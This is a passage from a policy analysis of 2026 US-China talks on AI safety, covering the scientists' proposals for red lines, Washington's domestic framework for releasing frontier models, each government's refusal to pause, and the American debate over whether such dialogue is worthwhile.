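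IDAIS is an unlikely source of the presidents' decision to extend the nuclear agreement to military operations in general, since its statements leave out almost all military uses of AI. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams are better candidates because they had discussed "meaningful human control" of weapons for years. But even their ideas only partly match the decision, because Sun had proposed in May to extend the agreement to Britain, France and Russia and give it more detailed rules.

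Human involvement may also give people little control in practice if officers approve whatever the system proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

### What Washington did at home

The American policy that looks most like a London proposal is domestic. The scientists in London asked for levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Six weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating what the government calls a voluntary framework for advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes it as a secret licensing system in all but name. Washington applied export controls to Anthropic's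 Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but the delayed releases were public. They are a striking change for a president who had said that regulation would help China win. Still, the policy only partly resembles what the scientists proposed in London. They wanted thresholds in a legal compact that others could read, while the administration has kept its framework from the public and exempted Chinese open-weight models from it. Officials also knew that Mythos could find holes in banking software, which was reason enough to delay its release without a statement from London.

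### What neither government would accept

The two governments have agreed to warn each other, but neither has agreed to slow down or to accept binding limits on what its companies may build. On 8 September Bessent gave a reason for the American position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees some hope in this reasoning, because it implies that Chinese cooperation might change the American position. Unofficial dialogues could help test Bessent's belief that China won't pause, since scientists who meet Chinese colleagues can report whether anyone in Beijing is arguing for restraint.

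Trump's reasons for opposing guardrails leave less room for dialogue to change his position. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and in Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Learning more about Chinese intentions would not address his objection to regulation itself, and would only partly address his wish to stay ahead. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's government was holding the first talks while he was publicly rejecting guardrails.

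China has not offered to slow down either. After Amodei's essay, its foreign ministry criticized his call for the United States to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, and a pause that kept each country at its current level would have that effect.

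China's state broadcaster gave the clearest statement of the country's terms in a post at the end of the summer, which many observers took as a signal of official conditions for the September talks. The broadcaster said that the two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and that Washington should prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own. It also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This idea is closer to the scientists' red lines than anything in the governments' joint announcements, but the Chinese government may never adopt it.

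The Center for American Progress argues that Americans already meet much of the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. The first condition is harder to meet because each government would count its own main complaint as a security matter. Washington treats the copying of American models that way, and twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying them. Beijing regards the chip controls as economic coercion.

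The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated on 28 September (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The international body proposed by the Venice scientists would suit China's position better than Trump's. His "joint guardrails" are at least consistent with his dislike of global regulation, because only two countries would write them. They came as he was replacing the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, so he had domestic reasons to sound cautious. Until someone publishes the guardrails, no one can compare them with the scientists' proposals.

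### The American argument over talking to China

Some Americans think the talks are a mistake. Kimmel disagrees but presents their case fairly. The sceptics argue that China gives up very little in direct talks, and that long negotiations delay measures Washington might otherwise take. A government can join a dialogue to look responsible while it stalls anything binding. The two sides can also agree on a word, such as "controllable", and mean different things by it. The sceptics also point to 2015, when Xi agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. That promise depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and it did not last.

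A separate fear, which supporters of dialogue such as Singer share, is that Washington will give China chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. The evidence from 2026 is mostly reassuring. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Chinese government protested and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety, and China did not get those chips.

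The sceptics have a stronger case about China's motives. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times for *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* saw Xi's unusual warmth in Shenzhen as a way to stop further export controls. Kimmel responds that officials should leave export controls to the economic channels where they already discuss them, and keep the safety talks for dangers that affect both countries. But China's commerce ministry puts the AI dialogue inside an economic channel, and the same two men lead both. Officials who negotiate over both tariffs and AI incidents will find it difficult to keep the subjects apart, even if both sides want to.

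Former officials who favour talks argue from American self-interest rather than trust. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Talks let Americans see where Chinese AI is going and what succeeds or fails there, which is a good answer to people who think that only China gains. But Chu also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, and a Chinese security official who reads this has good reason to send delegates who will say little.

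Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of the Americans. Before the September summit, some argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Sceptics in both countries believe the other government wants the meeting for its own advantage, and they are probably right. This is compatible with Kelman's "uneasy coalition", which needs only partners with their own reasons for taking part.

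Kimmel also tried to find out why former negotiators and participants in unofficial talks see the prospects so differently. He asked seven former officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people from track two or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for the new dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable on most of them. But the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

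The thirteen people Kimmel found through his own contacts and referrals are too few to represent either profession, but the pattern fits the rest of the American record. The former officials accepted that the dangers matter but doubted that talks with Beijing would achieve anything, a doubt the scientists' statements barely address. Another joint statement about the dangers would therefore do little to change their minds. Kimmel advises people who work on AI safety to prepare their arguments for officials who have been through years of difficult talks with China. He suggests starting with AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where both groups of experts and both governments have the most reason to agree.
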